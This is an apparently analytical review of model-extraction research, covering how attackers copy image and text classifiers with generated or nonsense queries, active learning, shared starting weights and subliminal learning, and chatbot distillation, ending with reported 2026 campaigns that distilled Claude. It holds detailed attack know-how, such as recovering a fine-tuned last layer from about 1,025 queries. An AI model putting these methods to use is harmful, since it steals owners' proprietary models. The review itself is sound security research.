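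Pape and colleagues found a larger excess. Their smallest CIFAR-10 target was 83.6% accurate, and ten of their eleven surrogates agreed with it more often than that. The best agreed on 86.96% of pictures. The queries may explain the difference between the studies. Oliynyk and colleagues queried their targets with the targets' own training photographs, which a network usually labels correctly, so the attacker saw few mistakes to learn from. Pape and colleagues trained the target on half of the dataset and queried it with the other half, which contained 25,000 pictures. If the target was wrong as often on those as on the test pictures, the attacker received about 4,100 wrong labels. An attacker who wants to copy mistakes may therefore do better with pictures the target has never seen.

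Raj and Varma confirm that surrogates copy accurate targets more faithfully. With a large transformer as the surrogate, they reached 73.2% fidelity against a ResNet-18 target with 80.7% accuracy, and 94.3% against a transformer target with 97.6% accuracy. They conclude that targets built on large pretrained transformers are especially easy to steal, but on CIFAR-10 the targets' higher accuracy explains much of this. Both targets had only their last layer trained for the task. When Raj and Varma trained every layer, the ResNet targets reached 96.5% to 98.4% accuracy, and fidelity against them rose to between 91% and 94%, the same range as for transformers trained that way. The 94.3% is also a special case because the target and the surrogate were the same public network and probably differed only in the last layer.

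A surrogate can be more accurate than its target if it doesn't copy the target's mistakes. With 45,000 original photographs, the ResNet-34 surrogate of SimpleNet was 96.3% accurate, 4.5 percentage points higher than its target. A weak network's low accuracy therefore gives its owner little protection, because an attacker with good pictures and a pretrained surrogate may end up with a better network.

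Even with high fidelity, a surrogate's answers to individual inputs can also be uncertain. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, extracted a chest X-ray classifier with about 96% fidelity. They then made thousands of slightly different versions of the surrogate by randomly switching off 1% to 10% of its neurons. Fidelity hardly changed, but 30% to 74% of the X-rays received a different answer from at least one of 5,000 versions, depending on how many neurons were off.

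That range is less alarming than it sounds, because the chance of finding at least one disagreement grows with the number of versions. If each of 5,000 versions changed its answer on a random 0.01% of the X-rays, at least one version would change its answer on 39% of them. In the actual results, no single version differed from the original surrogate on more than 4.4% of the X-rays. On a task of predicting people's income, however, the worst version differed on 8 to 10% of cases, even with at most 3% of neurons off. Baltz and colleagues are right that a fidelity score does not identify a single copy, so someone who wants to know how the target treats a particular patient or applicant cannot rely on average agreement.

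### Misjudging the copy

To check whether the surrogate works, an attacker would naturally hold back some of the collected pictures and test it on them. Oliynyk and colleagues gave their attackers 5,000 pictures for this purpose. The table compares the accuracy the attacker would have measured with the accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test pictures, again for the ResNet-18 surrogate and the pretrained target.

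| Attacker's pictures | Queries | Accuracy on the attacker's own pictures | Accuracy on real test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 1,000 | 95.9% | 66.8% |
| Stable Diffusion | 5,000 | 96.9% | 72.0% |
| Stable Diffusion | 20,000 | 97.6% | 69.0% |
| Stable Diffusion | 45,000 | 97.7% | 73.8% |
| CINIC-10 | 45,000 | 77.5% | 91.4% |

An attacker using artificial pictures would have thought the surrogate nearly perfect, even though it was wrong on more than a quarter of real photographs. Measuring fidelity would not have helped, since the surrogate agreed with the target on 97.5% of the attacker's pictures but only 74.0% of the real ones. Between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, the attacker's score rose slightly while accuracy on real photographs fell by 3 points.

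With CINIC-10, the attacker would instead have thought the surrogate much worse than it was. Oliynyk and colleagues attribute both errors to how difficult the test pictures are. The generated pictures are cleaner and more alike than real photographs, while CINIC-10 pictures are harder to classify than those of CIFAR-10. An attacker whose surrogate scores 96% after only 1,000 queries should therefore suspect that the test is too easy, but cannot calculate the real accuracy from that score. Testing the surrogate on a few dozen hand-labeled real photographs would expose an error of this size.

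Testing the surrogate can also use queries. Measuring its fidelity on 5,000 held-back pictures requires 5,000 answers from the target, so an attack with a stated budget of 1,000 queries would send 6,000 in total. In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting test queries in the budget.

### Choosing queries and buying more

Pictures from a generator or the web cost little, so an attacker can collect many and pay only for answers about the most useful ones. This is called active learning. Oliynyk and colleagues used a version with the following steps:

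1. Query the target with a small random set of pictures and train the surrogate on the answers.
2. Estimate how much each remaining picture would have to change before the surrogate's answer changed, and keep those that need the smallest change. These are the pictures about which the surrogate is least sure.
3. From these, pick a set that differ from one another as much as possible, so that no two queries are nearly the same.
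4. Query the target with this set, add the answers to the collection, train the surrogate again from the beginning and return to the second step.

With artificial pictures and 10,000 queries, active learning improved the ResNet-18 surrogate's accuracy by between 3.6 and 4.9 points, depending on the target. For the pretrained target, the surrogate reached 75.4% accuracy, slightly more than in the attack that used all 45,000 pictures. With 1,000 or 5,000 queries, active learning changed accuracy by between −2.1 and +3.3 points. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that a surrogate trained on very few answers cannot yet be used to identify useful pictures. They also altered pictures to bring them closer to the surrogate's class boundaries, which changed accuracy by between −3.6 and +3.0 points.

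The gains were smaller with real photographs. Against the ResNet-34 trained from random weights, choosing or altering the queries raised accuracy from 92.0% to 93.1% with 10,000 original photographs, and from 84.8% to 85.9% with 10,000 from CINIC-10. Careful selection therefore adds a few points at most, much less than switching from artificial pictures to real ones.

A later attack scored much higher with artificial pictures. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes a surrogate that first trains on varied pictures from ready-made generators. On CIFAR-10, it reached 84.2% with 10,000 queries and 87.8% with 200,000. The two studies used different targets and training methods, so their scores are not directly comparable, but generated pictures can evidently take a surrogate beyond the seventies. Extra queries again helped only modestly, with 20 times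 as many adding less than 4 points.

A very large number of queries can make up for less suitable photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues list an earlier attack by Correia-Silva and colleagues in which a surrogate trained on 3.4 million photographs unrelated to the task reached 94.0% accuracy, while one trained on 269,000 photographs of the right classes reached 90.0%. Correia-Silva and colleagues concluded that random photographs are enough for an effective attack, but their unrelated set was almost 13 times as large. Accuracy also depends on the type of answer the protected network returns. In an attack by Atli and colleagues with 100,000 unrelated photographs, the surrogate reached 88.2% with soft labels and 53.6% with hard labels.

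At Google's minimum price in 2016, 45,000 queries would cost $22.50, while labeling as many pictures at Amazon's price of 4 cents each would cost $1,800. An attacker who has suitable photographs therefore saves most of the cost of labeling, and the owner can't rely on premise 5 for protection, because it concerns attackers with only artificial inputs. A strict limit on queries would protect the owner better. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of companies that use AI, in which outsiders could not query most systems at all and some systems allowed fewer than 1,000 or even 100 queries, although unlimited access was the second most common answer. With 1,000 artificial pictures, the pretrained ResNet-18 still reached 66.8%, while SimpleNet, starting from random weights, reached only 23.5%.

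## Pretrained image generators and shared starting weights

An attacker who has no pictures can download Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image generator. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* that such a generator was very likely trained on pictures similar to the owner's, because companies train generators on huge collections (the paper cites 400 million captioned pictures from the internet). By that reasoning, the attack works because the generator can give the attacker pictures like the owner's.

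The attacker can also download a classifier to use as the surrogate, and it may be related to the public network the owner built the target from. Sometimes it is the same network, so the target and surrogate start from identical weights. Training the surrogate on the target's answers can then give it skills that seem unrelated to those answers.

### Searching for pictures that confuse the target

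Stable Diffusion builds each picture from a latent, a compressed description made of 16,384 numbers. *DiMEx* looks for latents whose pictures leave the target unsure. With $G(z)$ for the picture made from latent $z$ and $f$ for the target, it tries to maximize the entropy

$$H(z) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(G(z))_k \log f(G(z))_k$$

The entropy of the target's prediction is 0 when the target is certain, 0.69 when it is split evenly between two classes and 2.30 when it is split evenly among ten. Pictures that produce high entropy lie near the target's class boundaries, where its answers are most useful to the attacker.

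Searching 16,384 dimensions would take too many queries, so the attack searches a much shorter list of numbers $\theta$ and converts it with a fixed random matrix, $z = A\theta$. It then repeats these steps:

1. A statistical model predicts the entropy of untried lists from the results so far, and the attacker picks a promising one.
2. The attacker makes several slightly altered copies of its latent, and the generator turns them into pictures.
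3. The attacker queries the target with these pictures, keeps the answers for training the surrogate and updates the statistical model.

The generator's weights never change, so the attack uses no queries to train it. The table gives the surrogate's fidelity in percent with hard labels.

| Target | Source of queries | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | DiMEx | 52.1 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
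| SVHN | ImageNet photographs | 45.2 | 68.4 | 91.2 |
| SVHN | Generator trained from random weights | 35.6 | 75.2 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | DiMEx | 41.5 | 68.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs | 35.4 | 55.2 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Generator trained from random weights | 25.1 | 62.3 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | DiMEx | 20.0 | 45.0 | 59.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet photographs | 15.0 | 35.0 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Generator trained from random weights | 5.0 | 18.0 | 40.0 |

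On images of house numbers, the pretrained generator leads by 16.5 points after 2,000 queries and trails by almost 2 after 100,000. The initial lead matters most if the service cuts customers off early, but a surrogate that agrees with the target on half of the images is still a poor copy.

Hard labels name only one class, so their entropy is always zero and can't guide the search. The search can instead compare the target's labels for the altered copies from step 2. If the target gives different labels to nearly identical pictures, those pictures must lie close to a boundary.

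*DiMEx*'s figures for the generator trained from random weights are hard to believe. It credits that attack, by Truong and colleagues, with 85.2% fidelity after 100,000 hard-label queries, but the attack relies on tiny changes in the target's probabilities, which hard labels hide. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran it on CIFAR-10 in *Stealix* with 20 million queries. With soft labels they reached 87.4% accuracy, close to the original 88.1%, which suggests that the much lower 59.1% in the rerun by Nguyen and colleagues came from the settings used there. Rounding the pictures to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file cut accuracy to 76.4%, and hard labels cut it further, to 23.7%. A surrogate pretrained on ImageNet might explain part of the gap between that result and *DiMEx*'s. The comparison with ImageNet photographs is probably safer, and it puts the lead on house numbers at 7 points.

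### Descriptions that improve with the target's answers

Most people control an image generator with text prompts, but an obvious prompt can produce images that the target network doesn't assign to the intended class. Zhuang and colleagues attacked a network that classifies satellite images by land use. When they asked for "an aerial view of a residential area", the network classified only 8.8% of the resulting images as residential.

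Their attack assumes that the attacker has one real picture per class and doesn't know the class names. It uses a second public model, which measures how well a text matches a picture, and works on one class at a time:

1. A program adjusts a random 16-token text until it matches the real picture and any generated pictures that the target has assigned to the class, while matching the rejected ones as little as possible.
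2. The generator makes ten pictures from the text, and the attacker counts how many of them the target assigns to the class.
3. The attacker keeps the example pictures behind the most successful texts, mixes them and starts again.

For the class "person", the only real picture also showed a large dog, so the first text produced pictures of dogs, and the target classified none of them as "person". Once the program had a dog picture as a counterexample, it found a text that produced ten pictures the target classified as "person", out of ten. The successful texts are mostly gibberish to humans.

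The next table compares accuracy, in percent, with up to 500 hard-label queries per class. PASCAL contains photographs sorted by their largest object, and DomainNet mixes photographs with sketches and paintings. The last two rows are medical tasks.

| Target's task | Target | Original data | Stealix | Generator given class names | Unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 98.2 | 95.6 | 65.9 | 51.2 | 40.1 |
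| PASCAL | 82.7 | 34.6 | 40.0 | 24.0 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 76.7 | 49.6 | 27.4 | 24.4 |
| DomainNet | 83.9 | 74.6 | 48.4 | 31.9 | 39.3 |
| Tumor tissue | 91.2 | 76.3 | 62.2 | 61.8 | 50.0 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 61.7 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 56.1 | 56.1 |

Better descriptions clearly help on the first four tasks. On PASCAL, pictures generated from them work better than the original data, but only because the owner had 73 pictures per class, while the generator could make 500.

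Zhuang and colleagues also tested how well an attacker could do without the target, using a simpler method that learns a description from the one real picture. A surrogate trained on satellite images generated this way reached 29.9% without the target's outputs and 59.0% with them. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 18.9% and 26.7%. The target's outputs therefore helped these surrogates a good deal, particularly on satellite images.

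Stealix also worked on a public sexual-image classifier trained on private data. When prompted with the class names, the generator failed to produce unsafe pictures, and the surrogate did no better than guessing. Stealix reached 73.0% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for the target, on a test set of only 200 pictures.

### A copy that needs almost no queries

*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* takes the opposite approach and relies mainly on the generator to train the surrogate. The attacker generates 200,000 pictures with prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, then trains the surrogate on them, using the class names as labels, before sending any queries.

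On CIFAR-10, the surrogate was 80.6% accurate before the hard-label queries and 81.5% accurate after 5,000 of them. (One passage in the study gives 87% for the same budget, which is closer to its soft-label result of 88.8%.) The hard labels added about one point, and the rest came from Stable Diffusion and the attacker's knowledge of the class names. The study reports a large lead over DisGUIDE, which reached 12.6% with the same budget, but DisGUIDE starts with an untrained surrogate.

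Querying the target improved the surrogate more on CIFAR-100, where it started at 45.5% and reached 60.5% after 150,000 hard-label queries, or 72.3% with soft labels. On one selection of ten ImageNet classes, the study reports 73.6% after 30 queries. Thirty labels are too few to train a model to distinguish ten classes, so the surrogate must have had nearly all of that ability before the queries.

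These results bear on what "data-free" should mean. Ye and colleagues and *DiMEx* use the term for attackers who have a generator trained on other people's photographs. The attacker in *Stealix* doesn't qualify because they have one picture per class, although one photograph of a frog is far less useful than a generator trained on thousands of them. The term accurately describes what the attacker collected, but an owner can't tell from it whether the target leaked anything.

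A better report would give the surrogate's accuracy both before the first query and after the last. A surrogate that starts at 80.6% accuracy is a serious threat to an owner who sells a classifier of everyday objects, but hiding the classifier better would hardly reduce that threat, because the attacker barely needs the classifier.

### Tissue, retinas and skin

Ye and colleagues' argument depends on the generator having been trained on similar pictures. Zhuang and colleagues tested the argument on two medical tasks where that is doubtful. Their results are in the last rows of the table above.

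Telling tumor tissue from benign tissue is a two-class task, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Stealix reached 62.2%, while the same number of original pictures gave 76.3%. Its improved descriptions added only 0.4 percentage points over the plain class names, presumably because no wording helps a generator produce images of a kind that was rare in its training data.

The surrogate for diabetic eye disease did much better, scoring 58.0% against the target's 61.7%. But the generated pictures don't resemble retinas, and CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles worked nearly as well, at 56.1%, so this result is weak evidence for the value of a generator.

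Ye and colleagues report a far more successful attack on a medical classifier that detects melanoma in pictures of skin. Their attacker knows the class names, generates examples of each class with a version of Stable Diffusion, and discards those that the target assigns to the wrong class. The attacker then adds more and more random noise to each picture until the target's prediction changes, and trains the surrogate on the noisy versions made before the change. A final step removes pictures for which the target's output is unusual for their class. The surrogate reached 90.1% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for the target and 90.7% for a surrogate trained on the original data. Without the noisy versions, it reached 81.6%.

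Skin may be an easier subject. Pictures of moles are common on the web, and Ye and colleagues shrank all their images to 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves little more than a colored patch. The two groups also used different attacks, so the comparison can't show how much the subject affects the results.

Ye and colleagues worried that the generator's training data might have included the standard test pictures, so they built a new test set from ten videos of dogs, cats and birds, including four they filmed themselves. Their surrogate was 86.1% accurate on it, which makes it unlikely that the attack relies on memorized test pictures. The result doesn't show that the attack works on subjects that are rare in the generator's training data, since cats are among the most common.

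Specializing in an unusual subject may not protect a model for long. *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* (Zhuang, 2025) describes an attack on medical models that read images and produce text. The attack needs no medical data and instead alters ordinary photographs to bring them closer to the target's medical domain. For now, specialized classifiers seem better protected against attacks that use generators than classifiers for everyday objects, but the lack of a good generator doesn't stop attackers who can work without one.

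### The design of the target and its relatives

Keeping a network's architecture secret seems to give little protection against extraction by training. When Zhuang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 trained on satellite images, a surrogate with the same design reached 67.9%. The smaller ResNet-18 reached 65.9%, and VGG-16, an older and different design, reached 66.0%. Only MobileNet, a small network for phones, scored much lower, at 51.9%, and it also scored lower when trained on the original data. A ResNet-18 surrogate did better against a VGG-16 target (73.4%) than against another ResNet-18 (66.2%).

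Training the surrogate on generated pictures beforehand matters far more. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, leaving out this step lowered the CIFAR-10 result from 81.8% to 47.9% with the same 5,000 queries, and the Tiny ImageNet result from 45.9% to 36.8% with 200,000 queries.

It is less clear whether the surrogate gains anything extra from being related to the target. *DiMEx* repeats Raj and Varma's claim that targets tuned from large public transformers are easier to copy, and attributes the effect to features such networks share. Raj and Varma's results don't settle this, because their transformers were generally also the more capable networks.

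The mistakes a surrogate shares with its target may be better evidence of the effect of shared starting weights. The pretrained surrogate of Oliynyk and colleagues repeated a much larger share of the target's mistakes when the target was pretrained too. Shared features would explain this, but the pretrained target also made fewer mistakes, probably on pictures that confuse many networks, so a surrogate could repeat them without sharing the target's features. Testing this would require attacking one target with two equally good surrogates, only one of them tuned from the same public network as the target.

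### The same starting weights

Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up its teacher's skills from outputs that seem unrelated to those skills, provided both models start from the same weights. They named this effect subliminal learning in 2025.

They proved a theorem about the simplest case, in which the teacher has taken one small training step. Write $\theta_0$ for the shared starting weights and $L$ for the loss on the teacher's task. The step changes the teacher's weights by

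$$\Delta_T = -\epsilon\,\nabla L(\theta_0)$$

On an input $x$, the teacher's outputs change by about $J(x)\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J(x)$ records how strongly each output depends on each weight. The student now takes one small step from $\theta_0$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With step size $\alpha$ and an average over whatever inputs the student sees, its weights change by

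$$\Delta_S \approx \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\Delta_T\right]$$

The effect on the student's loss on the teacher's task is therefore

$$\nabla L(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta_S \approx -\frac{\alpha}{\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\|J(x)\Delta_T\|^2\right] \le 0$$

An average of squares can't be negative, so the student's loss goes down or stays level whether the inputs are photographs, noise or anything else. The student learns nothing only if training didn't change the teacher's outputs on those inputs.

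The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights, because they then have different $J(x)$ and the gap between their outputs comes mostly from their unrelated starting points. A step that closes this gap may raise the loss on the teacher's task as easily as lower it.

The theorem gives no estimate of how much a student will learn, and real teachers take thousands of training steps. Cloud and colleagues tested the effect on handwritten digits. They gave the teacher, a small network, ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning, and trained only the ten. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match the three extra outputs, using only images of noise. The student classified more than half of the real test digits correctly without being trained on any digit images or labels.

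This happens because all 13 outputs depend on the same hidden layers. Training the teacher on digits changes those layers, which also changes the extra outputs. When the student learns to match the extra outputs, its own hidden layers change in a similar way, so it can recognize digits even though its digit outputs still have their starting weights. A student with different starting weights did not learn to recognize digits.

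Despite that failure, a surrogate can learn from noise without shared starting weights, as the digit surrogate of Roberts and colleagues did. It was trained on the target's probabilities for the ten digits, which carry information about digits that any network can use. Shared starting weights are decisive when the target's outputs have no visible connection to the task. They hardly matter when the attacker has good data, as the clothing experiment of Jagielski and colleagues showed.

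### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

The best-known cases of subliminal learning involve language models. In the usual setup, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a researcher instructs a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and has it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A student model trained on these numbers sometimes starts naming the cat as its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and the open model Qwen2.5-7B, and another group found it in Gemma 3. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this setup, because the instruction changes the teacher's behavior but not its weights.

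The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. If so, an attacker who trains all of a language model's weights may see little of the effect. The theorem and the digit experiment don't depend on LoRA, so the criticism doesn't apply to them. The claim is also hard to test on GPT-4o, since OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

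*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that early in training, a student moves toward a whole group of traits similar to the teacher's, and the effects become more specific later. An attacker who relied on subliminal learning and stopped training early might therefore get a similar trait instead of the teacher's own.

### When an attacker has the starting weights

When an owner trains a network from scratch, its starting weights are random numbers that the owner has no reason to publish. If the owner instead fine-tunes a public network, an attacker who finds out which one can download all the starting weights except those of the new last layer.

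If the owner trained only the last layer, the attacker can do much better than the theorem suggests. All the other layers are public, so the attacker can run them and calculate exactly what the last layer receives for any input. The only unknown part is a linear model followed by a softmax, and with soft labels the equations for logistic regression apply. If the public layers produce 1,024 numbers, then 1,025 queries are enough to recover the classifier, however many classes it has. The queries can be noise, as long as the public layers turn them into independent lists of numbers and the service doesn't round its answers too coarsely. An owner can prevent this attack by training all the layers, or make it much harder by returning only hard labels.

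## Copying language models without their training data

Most owners of a text classifier start from a public language model, so an attacker can usually download the same model or a better one. Random queries are also more useful for text than for images, because a random word keeps its meaning while a random pixel has none by itself. For example, a movie-review classifier that receives "carpet dreadful seven the boring" will probably lean toward a negative answer. Training the surrogate on that answer helps it associate "dreadful" and "boring" with negative reviews, which also holds for real reviews.

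Text has one disadvantage for the attacker, which is that words can't be changed by tiny amounts, as pictures are in many generator attacks on image classifiers. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) had little success searching for informative queries by swapping words, but had much more success sending large numbers of nonsensical queries.

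### Nonsense queries against BERT

Their targets were versions of BERT, a public language model that Google trained to fill in missing words in ordinary text. To build a target, they added one new layer to BERT and fine-tuned the whole network on one of four tasks:

- SST2: decide whether a sentence from a movie review is positive or negative.
- MNLI: decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither.
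- SQuAD: find the answer to a question in a paragraph.
- BoolQ: answer a yes-or-no question about a paragraph.

The attacker also fine-tuned the public BERT, but on the target's answers. The queries were either random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary or real Wikipedia sentences and paragraphs. In every row of the table except the last, the attacker sent as many queries as the target had training examples. SQuAD scores are F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The other scores are accuracy, and the costs are estimates based on Google's prices at the time.

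| Task | Queries | Cost | Target | Random words | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | failed | 66.8% |
| BoolQ | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | – | 72.7% |

On movie reviews, a copy trained on random words scored only 3 points below the target. When the target returned hard labels instead of probabilities, the Wikipedia attack lost only 0.1 points on SST2, 0.7 on MNLI and 0.8 on BoolQ, whereas the image attack by Atli and colleagues with unrelated photographs had lost about 35 points. A pretrained surrogate may need less information per answer because it already represents language well. The small number of classes in these tasks probably helped too.

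SQuAD's paragraphs come from Wikipedia, so an attacker using Wikipedia text had nearly the original data for half of each query and lacked only the questions. Replacing the attacker's paragraphs with SQuAD's own raised the share of exactly correct answers only from 77.1% to 78.1%. Movie reviews and most MNLI sentences don't come from Wikipedia, so the results for those tasks are better evidence that an attacker doesn't need data from the same source as the target's training data.

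Krishna and colleagues also trained their target models on smaller shares of the real data, which shows what an attacker could do with correctly labeled examples. On SST2, a tenth of the sentences gave 90.4% accuracy, about the same as 67,349 nonsense queries. Labeling that tenth would cost about $270 at the 4 cents Amazon charged to label a picture, so the nonsense queries were cheaper. On MNLI, a tenth of the real pairs gave 81.9%, while the best extraction gave 79.7% after nearly 2 million Wikipedia queries costing about $1,900. Labeling that tenth of the pairs would have cost about $1,600 at the same rate, although judging two sentences takes longer than labeling a picture. An attacker who could collect suitable pairs would have had little reason to query the MNLI target.

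### Why nonsense works

Finding an answer in a paragraph depends on how the question relates to the text, so the meaning of single words can't explain everything. For SQuAD, the attacker made each nonsense question by picking words from the nonsense paragraph. Starting each question with a word such as "what" and ending it with a question mark raised the share of exactly correct answers on real questions from 57.6% to 68.5%. Drawing words in proportion to how often they appear in Wikipedia, instead of all equally often, helped by a similar amount.

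The targets' answers to nonsense questions were partly arbitrary. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD targets that differed only in their random settings. The targets agreed with one another at an F1 of 90.4 on real test questions, but only 41.2 on random words. Much of what a surrogate learns from nonsense therefore reflects chance differences in how its target was trained. Surrogates trained on queries where all five targets agreed beat surrogates trained on the same number of randomly chosen queries. A real attacker has only one target and can't select queries this way, but might be able to use several surrogates instead.

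Three people then tried to answer the nonsense questions on which all five targets had agreed. They matched the targets' exact answer 22% of the time, compared with 77% for real SQuAD questions. They reported choosing names and phrases near words that the question shared with the paragraph. The targets probably use the same shortcut, which a surrogate can learn without understanding the text. Most of the agreement among the targets remains unexplained.

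Fidelity was also lower than one might expect from the accuracy figures. The MNLI copy made from random words agreed with its target on 80.4% of real pairs, and the Wikipedia copy on 82.2%. As with images, the copies failed to reproduce many of the target's errors.

### Tasks that resisted

An attacker must choose queries more carefully when the task is to compare two sentences than when it is to judge one. On MNLI, when the attacker sent two unrelated Wikipedia sentences, the target nearly always answered "neutral" or "contradiction", and the surrogate reached only 52.0%. When the second sentence was a shuffled copy of the first, the target mostly answered that the first supported it, and the surrogate reached 56.1%. Making the second sentence by replacing three words of the first gave a better mix of answers, and the surrogate reached 76.0%. The rare-sneaker problem with noise pictures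 had the same cause, but here a person with a little knowledge of the task, which random words don't supply, could fix it with a simple rule.

No such rule made the attack work on BoolQ. With random words, the surrogate's training never reached a useful solution. Krishna and colleagues suspect that yes-or-no answers carry too little information about such a complex task, or that the target was too inaccurate to learn from. Even with Wikipedia paragraphs, the first copy was weak. It scored 66.8%, while always giving the more common answer scores 62.1%, so it recovered about a third of the target's gain over that baseline. With 50 times as many queries, it recovered about three quarters.

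The other failure was on SQuAD 2.0, a version of the dataset in which a third of the questions have no answer in the paragraph. A target trained on it returned "no answer" for 97.2% of the random-word queries and 78.6% of the Wikipedia ones. On real questions that do have an answer, the copy trained on random-word queries scored 26.6 and the one trained on Wikipedia queries scored 67.6, against the target's 82.1. The attacker can discard most of the "no answer" replies, but then needs more queries to collect enough of the others. An ordinary classifier assigns a class to every input, and the SQuAD 2.0 results show that an attacker's success depends heavily on this.

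### A stronger surrogate or a related one

The same experiments test premise 3, that the surrogate starts with no relevant knowledge. Krishna and colleagues attacked the SQuAD target with QANet, a small network with 1.3 million weights and none of BERT's pretraining. QANet scored 79.5 when trained on the target's answers to the original questions, so it was large enough to do the task fairly well. It scored 58.9 when the queries came from Wikipedia and 55.9 when they were random words.

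Nonsense queries seem to work on language models mostly because the surrogate has already learned language from pretraining. When Wikipedia queries replaced the original data, a pretrained BERT surrogate lost only 4.5 points, while a QANet surrogate lost 20.6. QANet still used a public table of word meanings learned from other text, and without it, its score on random words fell to 43.2. The two networks also differ in size and design, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of pretraining, but design alone is unlikely to explain a 16-point gap.

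A surrogate seems to benefit from starting with the same pretrained weights as its target. BERT comes in a large and a small size, with separate pretrained weights. A small surrogate reached 75.7% on MNLI when the target was also the small BERT, and 72.5% when the target was the large one, even though the large target was probably the better teacher.

An attacker can make up for starting from a different public language model than the owner did by choosing a stronger one. When the target was a large BERT, a copy built from XLNet using Wikipedia queries scored 89.2 on SQuAD, compared with 86.1 for a copy built from the large BERT. XLNet also beats BERT by 2.2 points when both train on the original data, so most of its 3.1-point lead reflects its general quality. An attacker who doesn't know which public model the owner used can reasonably take the best one available.

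### Style, a narrow skill and general ability

A chatbot doesn't choose from a short list of classes. It writes its answer one token at a time, and the surrogate trains to predict each token from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \hat f\left(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the target's answer. Each token works like a hard label with tens of thousands of possible classes, so a single query that returns 500 tokens gives the attacker 500 labels. Exact recovery has worked only for the last layer of such models, so an attacker who wants to copy the rest has to train a surrogate this way.

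The surrogate quickly learns to imitate the target's writing style, but it is much less certain that it also acquires the target's knowledge. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained public models on ChatGPT's answers and asked people to compare the results with ChatGPT itself. The raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good or better. But on a standard trivia set, a surrogate with 13 billion weights answered 20% of the questions correctly before any imitation and 15% after training on a broad mix of conversations with ChatGPT. Its answers had become more fluent, and raters who didn't check the facts missed the drop in accuracy.

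The same group then had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers modeled on a few examples from the trivia set. Training on these raised the surrogate's score from 20% to 27%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. The surrogate therefore learned a narrow skill from machine-written prompts, although broad imitation had given it little beyond style. The gain may partly come from learning the short format the test expects.

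Results from 2025 suggest that written reasoning transfers far more ability than short answers do. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a public model from Alibaba, on 1,000 difficult questions with worked solutions from Google's Gemini. Its score rose from 8 to 15 out of 30 on a demanding American mathematics contest, and from 49% to about 57% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The solutions probably taught Qwen to work through a problem at length and check its steps, using knowledge it already had, because a thousand solutions can't contain much mathematics it had never seen. The questions were real and chosen for difficulty, so this attacker had good problem-domain data despite lacking the target's training data.

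DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model compares a student model trained on a teacher's answers with one trained without a teacher, which most extraction studies don't do. The company trained one copy of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 of R1's answers, and that copy solved 72.6% of the same contest's problems. Another copy practiced on problems by trial and error and solved 47.0%. Training on R1's answers therefore raised the score about 25 points above what the student reached alone with that much practice. DeepSeek owned R1, so this wasn't theft, but a competitor with R1's written reasoning would have gained as much.

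All three experiments measure performance on particular tests. A surrogate that gained general ability would also improve on tasks unlike those in its prompts, and the science result is weak evidence of this because the thousand questions included science. An attacker who wants a generally capable model therefore has to use prompts that cover many skills or start from a surrogate that is already capable.

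### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Large companies can do both. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of training their models on answers from Claude, its family of language models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed each campaign to its developer with "high confidence". Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives much higher counts from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September.

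| Company | February disclosure | September disclosure | Reported purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July | Reasoning records for its Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Coding, tool use, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | Coding and tool use |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning, grading of answers |
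| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million, June and July | Reasoning records for its GLM models |

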